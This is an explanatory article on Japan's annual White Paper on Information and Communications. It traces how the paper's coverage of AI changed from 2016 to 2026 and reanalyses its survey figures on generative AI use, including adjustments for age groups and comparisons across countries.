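# Japan's White Paper on Information and Communications and its coverage of AI

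## What the white paper is and how to find its AI material

The White Paper on Information and Communications (情報通信白書) is an annual report by Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications (総務省), which is responsible for telecommunications, broadcasting and parts of the country's AI policy. Each edition covers the communications industries, the ministry's policies, and how people, companies and public bodies use digital technology. Recent editions also include a four-country survey on generative AI, meaning AI that produces text, images, sound, video or code using patterns learned from data. The entire special feature of the 2026 edition, published on 24 July 2026, is about AI.

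### Publisher, title and official standing

The series dates from 1973, and the 2026 edition is the 54th. The Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications announced that edition in *Publication of "2026 Report on the Current State of Information and Communications"* (2026), which describes the white paper's aim as helping the public understand the state of the field and the direction of policy.

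Until 2000 a different body, the Ministry of Posts and Telecommunications, published the report under a different name. Hokkaido University Library's *日本の白書* (2018) lists the series as 通信白書 ("communications white paper") from 1973 to 2000 and as 情報通信白書 from 2001, so catalogue searches for older volumes need the earlier title. The record for *情報通信白書* in CiNii, Japan's shared catalogue of university libraries, also gives the alternative title ICT白書 from the 2013 edition onwards.

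The white paper's formal title is Report on the Current State of Information and Communications (情報通信に関する現状報告). It is common in Japan for a white paper to have both a popular and a formal title. *White Papers*, a guide from the National Diet Library, sorts government white papers into three classes: those the cabinet is required by law to submit to the Diet, Japan's parliament; those ministers present at cabinet meetings, where officials hand out copies; and all other reports called white papers. Reports in the first two classes have a plain "original office's edition", often with a formal title, and a trade edition with the same contents for sale to the public.

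The class of the information and communications white paper is unclear. The library lists it under the ministry without assigning it a class, and the ministry's announcement mentions neither the cabinet nor the Diet. There is indirect evidence that it is a report that goes to the cabinet or the Diet. It has the formal title typical of such reports, and the footer of 総務省's *令和8年版 情報通信白書の概要* (2026), a one-page outline, marks the text as common to a trade edition and a ministry edition, which also fits the pattern. This is not proof, so "the ministry's official annual report" is the safer description.

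### How an edition comes together

The ministry's Economic Research Office (情報通信経済室) probably drafts the white paper. 総務省's *令和８年版情報通信白書の二次利用について* (2026), the terms of reuse for the 2026 edition, lists the office as the contact for questions. *Overview of the 2025 White Paper on Information and Communications in Japan*, the ministry's English digest of the previous edition, carries the office's name. Neither document names a drafter.

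The AI usage figures come from a study that the ministry commissions each fiscal year. For the 2026 edition, the contractor ran two online questionnaires in Japan, the United States, Germany and China in January and February 2026, one for the general public and one for company managers. According to the survey annex, 総務省's *付注* (2026), the public questionnaire covered digital literacy and attitudes to personal data besides AI, and the company one also covered organisation, staff and the use of virtual spaces.

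Other figures in the same volume come from different sources. The AI market forecasts use data that the ministry took from Statista, a commercial statistics firm, on 10 February 2026. The figures on internet use come from the ministry's own, much larger Communications Usage Trend Survey. Two charts a few pages apart may therefore describe different groups of people, so it is worth reading the source line under each chart before comparing them.

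The ministry added interviews to the chapter on companies. 総務省's *令和８年版情報通信白書（概要）* (2026), the slide overview of the edition, summarises two of them. Chugai, a large drug maker, described a staged strategy that runs from everyday use of generative AI to the redesign of whole business processes. Ainico, a smaller group in property and elderly care, calculated that it saves 2,247 working hours a year across its ten divisions through projects such as planning routes for driving its care clients. Ichiro Sato, a professor at the National Institute of Informatics, gave the expert view that managers should treat AI as an asset that gains value as know-how accumulates in it, and stop treating it as a cost. The ministry chose these companies because they were ahead of others, so their accounts illustrate what is possible in a Japanese firm.

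The files help fill in the rest of the timetable. The minister's foreword mentions a meeting in March. Layout stamps range from 28 May on the explanatory notes (総務省, *凡例*, 2026) to 6 July on the one-page outline. The full Japanese PDF went online on 24 July, so the survey answers were about five months old when readers first saw them. The ministry scheduled the printed book for early August, a free e-book for some time in August, and the web version, with its data files, for the end of the month. It also planned an English version and an update to a website for schoolchildren, but set no dates for them. The Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications' *Publication of "2025 Report on the Current State of Information and Communications"* (2025) shows much the same sequence a year earlier, starting on 8 July.

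### Where the AI material sits

Japanese editions use imperial era years. The Reiwa era began in 2019, so adding 2018 to a Reiwa year gives the Western year. For example, 令和8年版 (Reiwa 8) is the 2026 edition, abbreviated to "r08" in the ministry's web folder names. Editions from 2001 to 2018 use Heisei years, which convert by adding 1988.

The white paper mostly uses Western years. Its explanatory notes define 年 as a calendar year and 年度 as a fiscal year, which runs from April to March. This is why the survey from January and February 2026 is labelled "2025年度" (fiscal 2025).

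Every recent edition has two parts. Part I is a special feature on a theme that changes each year. Part II reports on markets and policy in nearly the same order each year. In the 2026 edition, all of Part I is about AI, but the market data and much of the international policy are in Part II. The page numbers below follow the contents list, 総務省's *本編目次*.

| AI material in the 2026 edition | Place | Pages |
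|---|---|---|
| Outlines of the AI Act and the government's AI Basic Plan | Part I, introduction | before 6 |
| Use by individuals, including their sense of risk | Part I, chapter 1 | 6–20 |
| Use by companies, with cases and interviews | Part I, chapter 2, section 1 | 21–46 |
| Small language models; AI in robots and machines | Part I, chapter 2, section 2 | 47–54 |
| Use by central and local government | Part I, chapter 2, section 3 | 55–56 |
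| Effects on memory, thinking and information habits | Part I, chapter 3, sections 1–2 | 57–60 |
| AI governance in Japan | Part I, chapter 3, section 3 | 61–62 |
| AI market and developments by country | Part II, chapter 1, section 9 | 116–117 |
| AI and cybersecurity policy | Part II, chapter 2, section 5 | 199 |
| Support for developing and evaluating language models | Part II, chapter 2, section 7 | 221 |
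| Hiroshima AI Process | Part II, chapter 2, section 8 | 232 |
| Survey method | Annex | 254 |

The 2025 edition covers AI in the same Part II sections. Its web contents page, 総務省's *令和7年版 情報通信白書の概要* (2025), lists the AI market in section 9 of the first chapter, and AI technology and the Hiroshima AI Process in sections 7 and 8 of the second. Readers need to search anew each year only for the Part I material.

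Figure numbers also show where a figure appears. Figure 2-1-9-3, on the world market for generative AI, is the third figure in Part II, chapter 1, section 9. Some figures have no number because they appear only in the online data collection (データ集), where the ministry posts data related to both parts. These include a ranking of countries in AI and a count of AI patent applications in Japan from 1988 to 2023.

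Three policy names come up repeatedly, starting with the minister's foreword, 総務省's *令和8年版情報通信白書の公表にあたって* (2026). The Hiroshima AI Process is a G7 initiative, begun under Japan's presidency in 2023, that produced guiding principles and a code of conduct for organisations developing advanced AI. The AI Act is Japan's 2025 law to promote AI research, development and use. It has been in full force since 1 September 2025 and is unrelated to the European Union's law of the same name. The AI Guidelines for Business are voluntary guidance for AI developers, providers and users. The ministry and the economy ministry first issued them in April 2024, and they reached version 1.2 in March 2026.

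### Japanese text, English digests and reuse

The full text of the *White Paper* exists only in Japanese. The Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications lists a summary for every edition from 2001 to 2025 on its English page for the paper.

Shorter digests leave out much more. The five-page English overview of the 2025 edition, published in the spring 2026 issue of the magazine *New Breeze*, covers only the first two of the special feature's three chapters and nothing from Part II. It includes the main survey results on AI, but compresses the Japanese edition's separate passages on domestic AI rules and international cooperation into part of one sentence. A search of the overview for "Hiroshima" or "AI Act" finds nothing. It was also late, since the contractor had already finished the next survey by spring 2026.

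The Japanese slide overview is a better starting point for current figures, since it came out with the white paper and consists largely of charts, which are easy to follow with machine translation. But after the structure page, no slide covers chapter 3 of the special feature, where the ministry discusses the country's governance arrangements and AI's effects on thinking. Readers need the full text for those subjects.

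The ministry licenses the 2026 edition under Creative Commons Attribution 4.0 (CC BY 4.0), which lets anyone copy, adapt and redistribute it, including commercially, if they name the source. The 2025 and 2024 editions carry the same licence, according to 総務省's *令和７年版情報通信白書の二次利用について* (2025) and 総務省's *令和６年版情報通信白書の二次利用について* (2024). The licence does not cover passages that credit a third party or the figures on a list of exceptions, in which others may hold rights.

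The AI material on that list includes the outlines of the AI Act and the AI Basic Plan, the charts of the world AI and generative AI markets, and many of the illustrations from company case studies. The charts of the AI usage survey, which people most often want to reproduce, are not on the list, so they are free to use. Plain numbers are not protected by copyright, and the ministry asks only for a credit when they are used.

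The ministry's model citation for unaltered text or charts is 出典：「令和８年版情報通信白書」（総務省）, followed by the page's URL and the licence. For adapted material, より作成 ("prepared from") goes after the ministry's name. A careful English citation would also give the edition year, the figure number and the fiscal year of the survey.

### Use by the press and in policy

News reports on the white paper tend to focus on the share of people in Japan who have ever used a generative AI service and compare it with other countries. On 8 July 2025 the Japanese agency Kyodo led with 26.7 percent for Japan, against 68.8 percent in the United States and 81.2 percent in China. The Pakistani agency APP carried the story as *Japan lagging in generative AI use with 26.7% adoption in FY 2024* (2025). The story left out Germany, the fourth country in the survey.

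A year later the regulatory news service MLex, in *Japan's AI adoption improves, but remains behind peers* (2026), reported that adoption had risen from 26.7 to 58.8 percent among individuals and from 55.2 to 86.4 percent among companies. The numbers are right, but MLex placed the new results "in 2025", although the contractor collected the answers in early 2026. Its summary also left out the ministry's footnote that the newer survey had added teenagers, which accounts for part of the increase. News reports of the figures usually omit such notes.

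Some writers cite the white paper alongside other evidence. The science journalist Tadamichi Koiwai (小岩井 2026) treated the 2026 edition and a survey of 1,442 generative AI users as signs that Japanese attitudes to AI are changing fast. The secretariat of the Cabinet Office's consumer commission ran the survey, which went to an expert panel on AI and consumer problems, so at least one policy body had its own recent figures.

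The white paper's influence on national AI policy is harder to trace. In the foreword, the minister promises that the ministry will continue its AI measures in light of the white paper's analysis, but the ministry publishes the white paper, so this doesn't show that anyone else relied on the survey. The Diet passed the AI Act in May 2025, two months before the 2025 edition came out, so any white paper figure in the published case for the law would have to come from the 2024 edition or an earlier one. The AI Basic Plan followed in December 2025, so its drafters could have seen the 26.7 percent figure.

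## Following the treatment of AI from the 2016 edition to the 2026 edition

Of the special features from 2016 to 2026, only the first and last have AI in their titles. The features in between cover AI under data, population decline and digital infrastructure. In the titles, ICT stands for information and communications technology, and IoT for the Internet of Things, meaning sensors and machines connected to a network.

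| Edition | Title of the special feature | Place of AI |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | IoT・ビッグデータ・AI～ネットワークとデータが創造する新たな価値～ (IoT, Big Data, and AI: New Values Created by Networks and Data) | One of three technologies; main subject of the chapter on work |
| 2017 | データ主導経済と社会変革 (The data-driven economy and social change) | A way to get value from data |
| 2018 | 人口減少時代のICTによる持続的成長 (Sustainable growth through ICT in an age of population decline) | A way to produce more with fewer workers |
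| 2019 | 進化するデジタル経済とその先にあるSociety 5.0 (The evolving digital economy and Society 5.0 beyond it) | Part of the digital economy |
| 2020 | 5Gが促すデジタル変革と新たな日常の構築 (Digital change driven by 5G and building a new daily life) | Minor |
| 2021 | デジタルで支える暮らしと経済 (Supporting life and the economy digitally) | Minor |
| 2022 | 情報通信白書刊行から50年～ICTとデジタル経済の変遷～ (Fifty years of the white paper: changes in ICT and the digital economy) | Minor |
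| 2023 | 新時代に求められる強靱・健全なデータ流通社会の実現に向けて (Towards a robust and healthy data society for a new era) | Generative AI as one new trend |
| 2024 | 令和6年能登半島地震における情報通信の状況 (Communications in the Noto Peninsula earthquake); 進化するデジタルテクノロジーとの共生 (Living with evolving digital technology) | Central to the second feature |
| 2025 | 広がりゆく「社会基盤」としてのデジタル (Digital technology as a growing "social infrastructure") | A major strand |
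| 2026 | AIの進展がもたらす多面的影響～人間とAIが健全に協働するデジタル社会の実現に向けて～ (The many effects of advances in AI: towards a digital society where people and AI work together healthily) | The whole feature |

The English title for 2016 is the official one, taken from the Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications' *Overview of 2016 White Paper on Information and Communications in Japan* (2016). The other English titles are plain translations.

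### 2016: growth and jobs

In 2016 the Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications (総務省) treated AI as the last step in a process: connected devices collect data, large databases store it, and AI analyses it and sends instructions back to machines and services. The ministry hoped that this would offset the effects of an ageing, shrinking population. *少子高齢化等我が国が抱える課題の解決とICT*, the first section of the feature, put the population aged 15 to 64 at 75.92 million in 2015 and cited a projection of 44.18 million for 2060.

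The 2016 edition's main estimate was that IoT, big data and AI could add about 33.1 trillion yen to real GDP in fiscal 2020. According to the ministry's slides on the edition, the ministry started from the Cabinet Office's baseline forecast of 557 trillion yen. It then asked companies how much new technology would change their investment, workforce and productivity by 2020, and applied the answers to the baseline, which gave 590 trillion. The estimate therefore depends on what companies expected. It doesn't include a separate figure for AI.

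The fourth chapter was about work. 総務省's *ICTの進化と雇用、働き方* acknowledged that people often discussed AI as a threat to jobs at the time. Frey and Osborne had estimated that 47 percent of American workers were in occupations that machines could probably take over, and a similar study gave 49 percent for Japan. 総務省's *人工知能（AI）の進化が雇用等に与える影響* (2016) pointed out that the Japanese figure covers only technical feasibility and ignores demand for labour. The ministry expected AI to take over some of the tasks in a job and leave the rest.

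In an interview for that section, the labour economist Isamu Yamamoto explained that if AI and a person are equally productive, the cheaper one gets the work, whether or not it is routine. He thought Japan's labour shortages, especially in services, could absorb people who lost their jobs this way. Most of the experts in a separate questionnaire were also optimistic. Of the 27 who replied, 23 said AI could make up for the shrinking labour supply, and no more than five chose any of the three harmful effects listed. However, 21 of the 27 were specialists in information technology.

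The chapter also reported an online survey of workers, which Nomura Research Institute, the contractor, conducted from 4 to 7 March 2016 with 1,106 people in Japan and 1,105 in the United States. According to the institute's report to the ministry (2016), half of each sample were clerks, drivers, production and construction workers, or restaurant staff, four occupations that earlier research had rated easy to automate. The other half were doctors and pharmacists, teachers, systems engineers, or nurses and carers.

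| Answer (2016 survey) | Japan | United States |
|---|---|---|
| My workplace already has AI | 5.0% | 13.7% |
| My workplace plans to introduce it | 5.6% | 16.5% |
| AI would have some or a very large impact on my work | 46.1% | 70.6% |
| I am in favour of AI in my workplace | 35.7% | 40.8% |
| I am against it | 17.3% | 35.4% |
| I am doing nothing to prepare for AI | 51.2% | 22.8% |

Japanese workers were less hostile to AI than American workers, but also less engaged with it. Among the Japanese workers, 47.0 percent were neither for nor against having it at work. The ministry worried more about this indifference than about automation. At the end of the chapter, it concluded that neglecting AI would hold back growth and so harm employment.

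Differences between the two groups of respondents may explain some of the gap. About three quarters of the Japanese respondents were men, compared with 43 percent of the Americans. In the easy-to-automate occupations, 30.6 percent of the Japanese respondents hardly used a computer at work, compared with 13.6 percent of the Americans. The figures cover only eight occupations, so they don't represent the views of either country's workforce as a whole.

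The Japanese question about AI's impact was hypothetical, but *ICT Progress and Employment*, the Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications' abridged English translation of the chapter, words it as if the impact had already happened ("has had some impact"). A reader of the translation could conclude that AI had already affected the work of 46 percent of Japanese respondents, when only 5 percent had it in their workplace.

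### 2017 to 2022: data, skills and Society 5.0

The 2017 feature shifted to data and presented AI as a tool for using it. According to a Japanese summary by the ITU Association of Japan (2017), the first chapter covers the smartphone economy, and the second describes 2017 as the first year of big data use.

In *第4次産業革命の総合分析*, part of the third chapter, 総務省 found that until about 2010 Japan had invested less in ICT than the United States, and that its investment had not always produced added value. The ministry argued that spending on IoT and AI could disappoint in the same way unless companies also changed their work processes and organisation, did research and trained staff.

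The larger goal was Society 5.0, the government's name for a society built on linked data and physical systems. It is numbered fifth, after hunting, farming, industrial and information societies. According to a 2017 article in ITUジャーナル on the ministry's IoT policy, IoT, big data, AI and robots bring about a "fourth industrial revolution", which creates a data-driven society. People then use the data to redesign economic and social activity and to solve problems such as labour shortages. In its 2016 growth strategy, the government expected the fourth industrial revolution to add 30 trillion yen in value by 2020.

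The theme of the 2018 edition was population decline. The ministry presented AI as one way to keep the economy growing with fewer workers, and discussed how jobs and skills would change. The 2019 edition, which had Society 5.0 in its title, included a primer on AI, machine learning and deep learning, but focused on what companies and workplaces had to reform before digital technology could bring benefits.

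The features from 2020 to 2022 contain little about AI, which appears mainly as one application among many. They cover 5G networks and life during the pandemic, digital services in everyday life, and the history of the field since the first white paper.

### 2023 to 2025: generative AI and Japan's position

Generative AI first appears in the 2023 feature, where the third chapter covers it in a section on new trends, alongside Web3 (services built on blockchains) and the metaverse. ChatGPT had been public for about half a year when the edition came out, and the ministry added generative AI to a feature already devoted to the flow of data. Most of the feature covers other topics, including the power of large platforms and the spread of false information.

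The 2024 edition had two features. The first covered communications during the earthquake that hit the Noto Peninsula on 1 January 2024. The second centred on AI, covering its history, problems and uptake. It included the ministry's first survey on generative AI use, in which 9.1 percent of Japanese respondents had ever used it. This article translates 共生 in the second feature's title as "living with", but the word also means coexistence.

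In 2025 the ministry described digital technology as "social infrastructure", meaning that daily life and business depend on it as they do on power or transport. AI was not yet fully part of this infrastructure, but the ministry expected it to be. The ministry was therefore concerned that foreign firms provide much of the cloud computing, platforms and AI that Japan uses, because a price rise, a change of terms or a failure abroad could affect the whole country.

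The ministry also cited Stanford University's ranking of countries by AI vitality, which combines indicators such as research, investment and skilled staff. Japan came ninth. The ranking is a reasonable sign of how active a country's AI sector is, but it doesn't measure how good Japanese models are or how many people use them. The ninth place is therefore evidence that Japan was behind in developing AI, while the usage figures are evidence of a separate problem, that its people and companies were slow to use it.

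The government gave both reasons for passing the AI Act. An official outline of the law, which the ministry reprinted in its introduction to the 2026 edition, begins with the statement that Japan is behind in developing and using AI.

### 2026: a feature about AI alone

The 2026 introduction explains the choice of theme. Ten years after Japan proposed principles for AI research at a G7 meeting, AI had spread through daily life and business, and its benefits and harms had become visible. The ministry gives energy use, false information and weaker critical thinking as examples of harm. This is why the title refers to people and AI working together "healthily".

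In the chapter on personal use, the ministry counted users and also asked people what generative AI is to them. According to the slides on the 2026 edition, 38.3 percent in Japan chose "machine or tool" and 10.9 percent chose "friend". In the United States 25.3 percent chose "friend", and in Germany 41.0 percent chose "counsellor". The ministry suggested that many people in the countries with higher use now treat AI as someone to share feelings with.

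The longest part of the feature is about companies. 総務省's *企業等におけるAI利用の進展* (2026) covers AI projects by area of business, from research to accounting. At the air conditioner maker Daikin, engineers wear cameras during repairs, and an AI system checks the footage for missed steps and sends the result to their phones. The drinks company Kirin fed ten years of board and strategy meeting minutes into an "AI executive", which staff use to test proposals before taking them to management.

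Most of these shorter accounts come from company announcements and the business press, and some describe plans rather than working systems, so each case needs checking before it is cited. Rohto, a drug maker, had only announced a trial of its system for managing factories and stock. CyberAgent, an advertising and internet company, hoped to generate video advertisements fully automatically by the end of 2026.

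The ministry's interviews go into more depth. It spoke to six companies and wrote up two at length, of which Chugai is the more detailed. Chugai made digital change a central part of its company strategy in 2020 and added a separate AI strategy in 2025, with three parts:

- "AI Everyday" is about individual work. Chugai built its own generative AI assistant for about 7,800 employees, and an average of about 5,400 use it.
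- "AI Everywhere" is about processes. Chugai had designed its procedures on the assumption that people would carry out every step, and is now rewriting them with AI built in.
- "AI Transformation" is the third and most ambitious stage. The company's longer-term aims include changing how it discovers drugs. It already uses machine learning to help design antibodies, and plans to automate more laboratory work with robots.

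Chugai also changed how it organises and pays for this work. A group in its digital department matches each business division's needs with new technology. Any employee can propose an idea, and the digital department pays for a first test without requiring a forecast of the return. Since 2024, a shared platform has given staff access to the latest models from several suppliers while tracking cost, security and use. For each process, the company decides which steps AI should do and where a person must take responsibility.

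The case is more useful as a description of how a large company can introduce an AI assistant than as evidence of results. The user numbers, which come from Chugai, show that people open the assistant, but the ministry gives no figure for drugs found sooner or money saved.

The smaller Ainico group does report a result, the saving of 2,247 hours a year mentioned earlier. Three projects account for 1,947 of those hours: automation in publicity (880), standard and automatic replies in property (897), and route planning in care (170). To achieve this, 21 employees met for about an hour a week for a year, or roughly 1,000 hours in total, not counting the work itself. If the savings last, they could still exceed the time spent on the project fairly quickly.

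The ministry drew a two-step model from its interviews. A company first gives staff safe, general-purpose tools and helps them find ways to use them. Managers then choose the areas that matter most to the business and redesign whole processes. As an example of the first step, the instant noodle maker Nissin picked suitable tasks in each department, wrote template prompts and measured the effect. More than 70 percent of its staff now use generative AI.

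The next section of the chapter covers small language models and physical AI. Small language models have far fewer parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) than the largest systems. They need less computing power and are easier for a company to run on its own equipment and adapt to a narrow field. Physical AI controls robots and machines, so it must handle sensors, movement and safety as well as language.

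The ministry presents this research as an area where Japan could use its strengths. This seems to respond to the problem it described in 2025. Japan would struggle to match American and Chinese spending on the largest models, but it has robot makers and manufacturers with decades of specialised data. Daikin, for instance, has started to develop its own language model to get more accurate answers about air conditioning. But the feature gives these topics eight pages and companies' use of AI 26, so it is much more about using AI than building it.

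### Telling a change of view from a change of theme

Part II is a better guide than the feature to changes in the ministry's view of AI, because its subjects stay nearly the same. If AI gains or loses a section there, or the ministry starts to measure something new, its view is more likely to have changed. A new feature may reflect only a different choice of theme, as in 2021, when AI was nearly absent from the feature.

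AI went from one topic in the 2025 edition's feature to the subject of the entire 2026 feature. This was largely a change of theme, because the AI sections of Part II stayed in the same places in both editions.

The 2016 slides give market figures for cloud services, data centres, smartphones and wearable devices, but not for AI. By 2025 AI had its own market section, so the ministry had come to see it as a separate industry before giving it a whole feature. In 2026 that section put the world AI market at $244 billion for 2025 and forecast $1,005 billion for 2031, with generative AI's share rising from 27 to 44 percent.

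The features seem to fall into three stages: first jobs and growth, then slow adoption, then living and working with AI. The evidence is strongest for the first stage. Employment had its own chapter in 2016, and none of the three chapters in 2026 is about it. In the 2026 company survey, the effect on jobs was one answer among many. In Japan, 10.7 percent of respondents expected generative AI to make their company rethink its staffing, for example through dismissals, transfers or new training, compared with 25.6 percent in the United States. More Japanese respondents, 26.8 percent, expected it to relieve staff shortages, as the ministry had hoped in 2016.

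The ministry complained about slow adoption from the start, not just in the middle of the period, and its diagnosis has hardly changed. In 2016 it said that Japanese companies bought technology mainly to cut costs, while American companies used it to develop products. In 2026 the effect that Japanese companies most often expected from generative AI was again efficiency (61.6 percent, against 32.2 percent for better products and services). In the other three countries, better products and services came first. The ministry's advice to redesign work around AI also resembles its advice from 2017. The surveys had different respondents and questions, so they can't show a trend in company behaviour.

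The white paper had already covered working alongside AI in 2016, when its survey asked workers how they would feel about AI as a boss, colleague or subordinate. Japanese workers objected most to having an AI boss. For nearly everyone who answered, this was a question about the future. By 2026, the ministry could ask people about AI they already used and interview companies that were deciding which work to leave to it.

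## Reading and comparing the figures on generative AI use

The white paper's most quoted AI figure is the experience rate, the share of respondents who use a generative AI service or have ever used one. Someone who tried ChatGPT once and gave up counts the same as someone who uses it all day, so the rate is a poor measure of how many people rely on generative AI.

The ministry has published the rate for three fiscal years:

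| | Fiscal 2023 | Fiscal 2024 | Fiscal 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edition | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
| Japan | 9.1% | 26.7% | 58.8% |
| United States | 46.3% | 68.8% | 75.6% |
| Germany | 34.6% | 59.2% | 75.6% |
| China | 56.3% | 81.2% | 93.6% |
| Dates of the survey | Jan–Feb 2024 | Jan–Feb 2025 | Jan–Feb 2026 |
| Ages | 20 and over | 20–69 | 15–69 |
| Respondents in Japan | 1,030 | 1,030 | 1,236 |
| Respondents in each other country | 520 | 520 | 624 |

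All three were online surveys of people who had signed up with a survey company. Each time, the contractor recruited 206 people from every age group in Japan and 104 from every age group in each other country. Even if these had been random samples, chance could move Japan's latest rate by about 3 percentage points either way. For a single age group, the margin is about 7 points in Japan and up to 10 elsewhere.

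The 9.1 percent comes from a different study. According to the annex to 総務省's *令和6年版 情報通信白書* (2024), that study also covered the United Kingdom, where the rate was 39.8 percent, and its oldest age group, "60 and over", had no upper limit. The annex includes a warning that some groups had few registered panel members, which may have biased the answers. The 2026 edition shows all three years in one chart and cites only the 2026 study, so its readers can't tell that the figures come from different studies.

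The wording may have changed too. *Penetration of Digital Technologies* (2024), MIC's English version of the 2024 survey chapter, refers to people "using" generative AI, including past users. The fiscal 2025 question was whether people had used at least one generative AI service at work or in daily life, and the results list six types of service with product names such as ChatGPT and Gemini. Seeing a familiar name could remind people that they had used that service. The rise from 9.1 to 26.7 percent is too large for these differences to explain fully, but its exact size is uncertain.

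### Taking the teenagers out

The teenagers added in fiscal 2025, aged 15 to 19, had the highest experience rate of any age group in Japan:

| Age group in Japan | Fiscal 2024 | Fiscal 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| 15–19 | not included | 91.7% |
| 20–29 | 44.7% | 78.2% |
| 30–39 | 23.8% | 56.3% |
| 40–49 | 29.6% | 49.0% |
| 50–59 | 19.9% | 44.2% |
| 60–69 | 15.5% | 33.5% |

Because the age groups are the same size, the published total is the simple average of their rates. The six rates for fiscal 2025 add up to 352.9, and dividing by six gives 58.8 percent. Without teenagers, the average is 52.2 percent, the figure the Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications (総務省) gives in a footnote.

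The footnote covers only Japan, but the same calculation works for the other countries. The ministry's slides give American rates of 91.3, 87.5, 79.8, 62.5 and 51.0 percent for the five adult groups, which average 74.4 percent.

| Country | Fiscal 2024 | Fiscal 2025, as published | Fiscal 2025, ages 20–69 | Rise for ages 20–69 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | 26.7% | 58.8% | 52.2% | 25.5 points |
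| United States | 68.8% | 75.6% | 74.4% | 5.6 points |
| Germany | 59.2% | 75.6% | 71.1% | 11.9 points |
| China | 81.2% | 93.6% | 93.1% | 11.9 points |

The published figures put Japan 17 percentage points behind the United States in fiscal 2025. Among people aged 20 to 69, the gap was 22 points, down from 42 a year earlier. The ministry's finding that Japan had the largest increase of the four countries still holds, but including teenagers accounts for about a fifth of the published 32-point rise. Japan's fiscal 2025 figure for ages 20 to 69, 52.2 percent, is the one to compare with the previous year's.

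The gap also depends on the type of service. In Japan, 55.0 percent of respondents had used text services such as ChatGPT, compared with 65.4 percent in the United States, a difference of only 10 points. About one American respondent in ten had used some other type of generative AI but no text service, compared with fewer than one in 25 in Japan. Among the Americans, 35.4 percent said they had used a service that writes program code. That seems high for a general population, and may mean that the American panel attracts people keen on technology.

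### Adjusting for the age of the population

Equal quotas give young people too much weight, because Japan has far more people in their fifties than in their late teens. The ministry did not correct for this in its totals.

Another survey in the same edition allows a rough correction. The ministry's research institute surveys 1,800 people aged 13 to 79 about their media use. 総務省 explains that the age quotas follow the resident register of January 2025 and that questionnaires are delivered to people's homes, so respondents don't have to belong to an online panel. The sample includes 140 people aged 13 to 19, 218 in their twenties, 235 in their thirties, 298 in their forties, 338 in their fifties and 274 in their sixties.

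The AI survey covers five of the seven ages from 13 to 19, so the 15 to 19 group gets a weight of about 100. The weights total 1,463, and the weighted average of the age groups' experience rates is about 53 percent. For ages 20 to 69 alone, the average is about 51 percent.

The fiscal 2025 survey leaves out people aged 70 and over because the panel had too few of them. If people in their seventies are no more likely to have tried generative AI than people in their sixties, the rate for ages 15 to 79 would be at most 50 percent. So "about half" describes the Japanese population better than "nearly 60 percent".

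The 53 percent isn't comparable with the published American figure of 75.6 percent, which would need the same kind of correction, using American population data. The unweighted rates for ages 20 to 69 are safer for international comparisons because the ministry calculated them the same way for each country.

### Checking the rate against another survey

The consumer commission conducted its survey in February 2026, at about the same time as the ministry's. *10代中心 55％に利用者急増 内閣府消費者委員会生成 AI調査* (2026) reports that 55 percent of people in Japan aged 10 and over use generative AI. The figure seems to come from the first stage, in which the commission screened 30,001 people to find users. The main survey had equal numbers of men and women in each of seven age groups up to "70 and over".

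The result is close to the ministry's 58.8 percent, though two differences between the surveys should make the commission's figure lower. The commission included people over 70, who probably use AI less, and counted only current users of generative AI, while the ministry also counted people who had stopped. The commission's figure is still a little above the 53 percent from the age correction. The people it screened may have been younger or more active online than the population, or the correction may be slightly too severe. Either way, both surveys indicate that generative AI had reached about half of the population by early 2026.

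### How often people use it

The ministry asked everyone who had tried generative AI how often they used it. The slides give the answers as shares of those users. Multiplying them by the experience rate gives shares of all respondents, which are more useful for comparing countries:

| Share of all respondents, fiscal 2025 | Japan | United States | Germany | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Have ever used generative AI | 59% | 76% | 76% | 94% |
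| Use it at least once a week | 38% | 58% | 58% | 81% |
| Use it almost every day | 18% | 36% | 34% | 40% |

Japan looks further behind in almost daily use. The share of people in Japan who have used generative AI is more than three quarters of the American share, but the share who use it almost daily is only half the American one. China's lead over the United States nearly disappears among almost daily users. American users are also the most likely to use AI for an hour or more almost every day, at 25.4 percent, compared with 17.0 percent of Chinese users and 11.1 percent of Japanese users.

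The two surveys' results for Japan are again similar. About 70 percent of generative AI users in the consumer commission's survey said they used it at least weekly, compared with 65 percent in the ministry's survey.

Japanese teenagers are the most likely to have tried generative AI, but among people who had tried it, those in their twenties were more likely to use it almost every day (38 percent, compared with 33 percent of those aged 15 to 19). The figure for those in their sixties was 12 percent. The most common purpose was understanding information, for which 33.7 percent of all Japanese respondents regularly used AI. Writing and editing came next, at 20.1 percent.

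### Why some people don't use it

People who had never used a text service could choose from a list of reasons:

| Reason for not using text services, fiscal 2025 | Japan | United States | Germany | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I don't need it in my life or work | 42.4% | 47.7% | 50.9% | 24.7% |
| I don't know how to use it | 38.8% | 18.5% | 16.5% | 32.9% |
| I worry about leaks, security or safety | 10.4% | 19.9% | 16.0% | 20.5% |

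The share who don't know how to use these services is more than twice as high in Japan as in the United States or Germany. Worry about security is a less common reason for not using them in Japan than elsewhere. The Chinese column covers only about 70 people, because nearly everyone in that sample had used a text service.

The Japanese answers hardly changed from the year before, when the Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications found that 40.4 percent saw no need and 38.6 percent didn't know how. But the group answering the question shrank from 76 to 45 percent of respondents. The share of all respondents who didn't know how to use text services fell from about 29 to 17 percent, although the addition of teenagers to the survey accounts for some of the drop.

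Among users in Japan, the most common reason for choosing generative AI was that it is free or cheap (53.9 percent), ahead of saving time and effort (42.8 percent). Americans were more likely than Japanese users to say they could ask AI things that are hard to ask other people.

### Who answers for the companies

In the company survey, managers from an online panel describe their own employers, so "86.4 percent of companies" means 86.4 percent of the managers counted, some of whom could work for the same company. The fiscal 2025 survey included 515 managers in Japan and 309 in each other country.

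Most of the respondents work for large companies. Readers can work this out without the annex from the share of respondents whose company had a policy of using generative AI, either actively or in limited areas. 総務省 reports 68.9 percent overall, 74.0 percent for large companies, and 58.1 percent for small and medium-sized ones. The overall figure is 10.8 points above the figure for smaller companies, and the large-company figure is 15.9 points above it. Dividing 10.8 by 15.9 gives 0.68, so about two thirds of the respondents must come from large companies. The annex confirms this, with 353 out of 515.

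Large companies here are those with at least 300 employees in industries such as manufacturing, construction and finance, and at least 100 in retail, wholesale and other services. Most Japanese companies are smaller than this, so 58.1 percent is a better guide than 68.9 percent to a typical company in the survey's target group.

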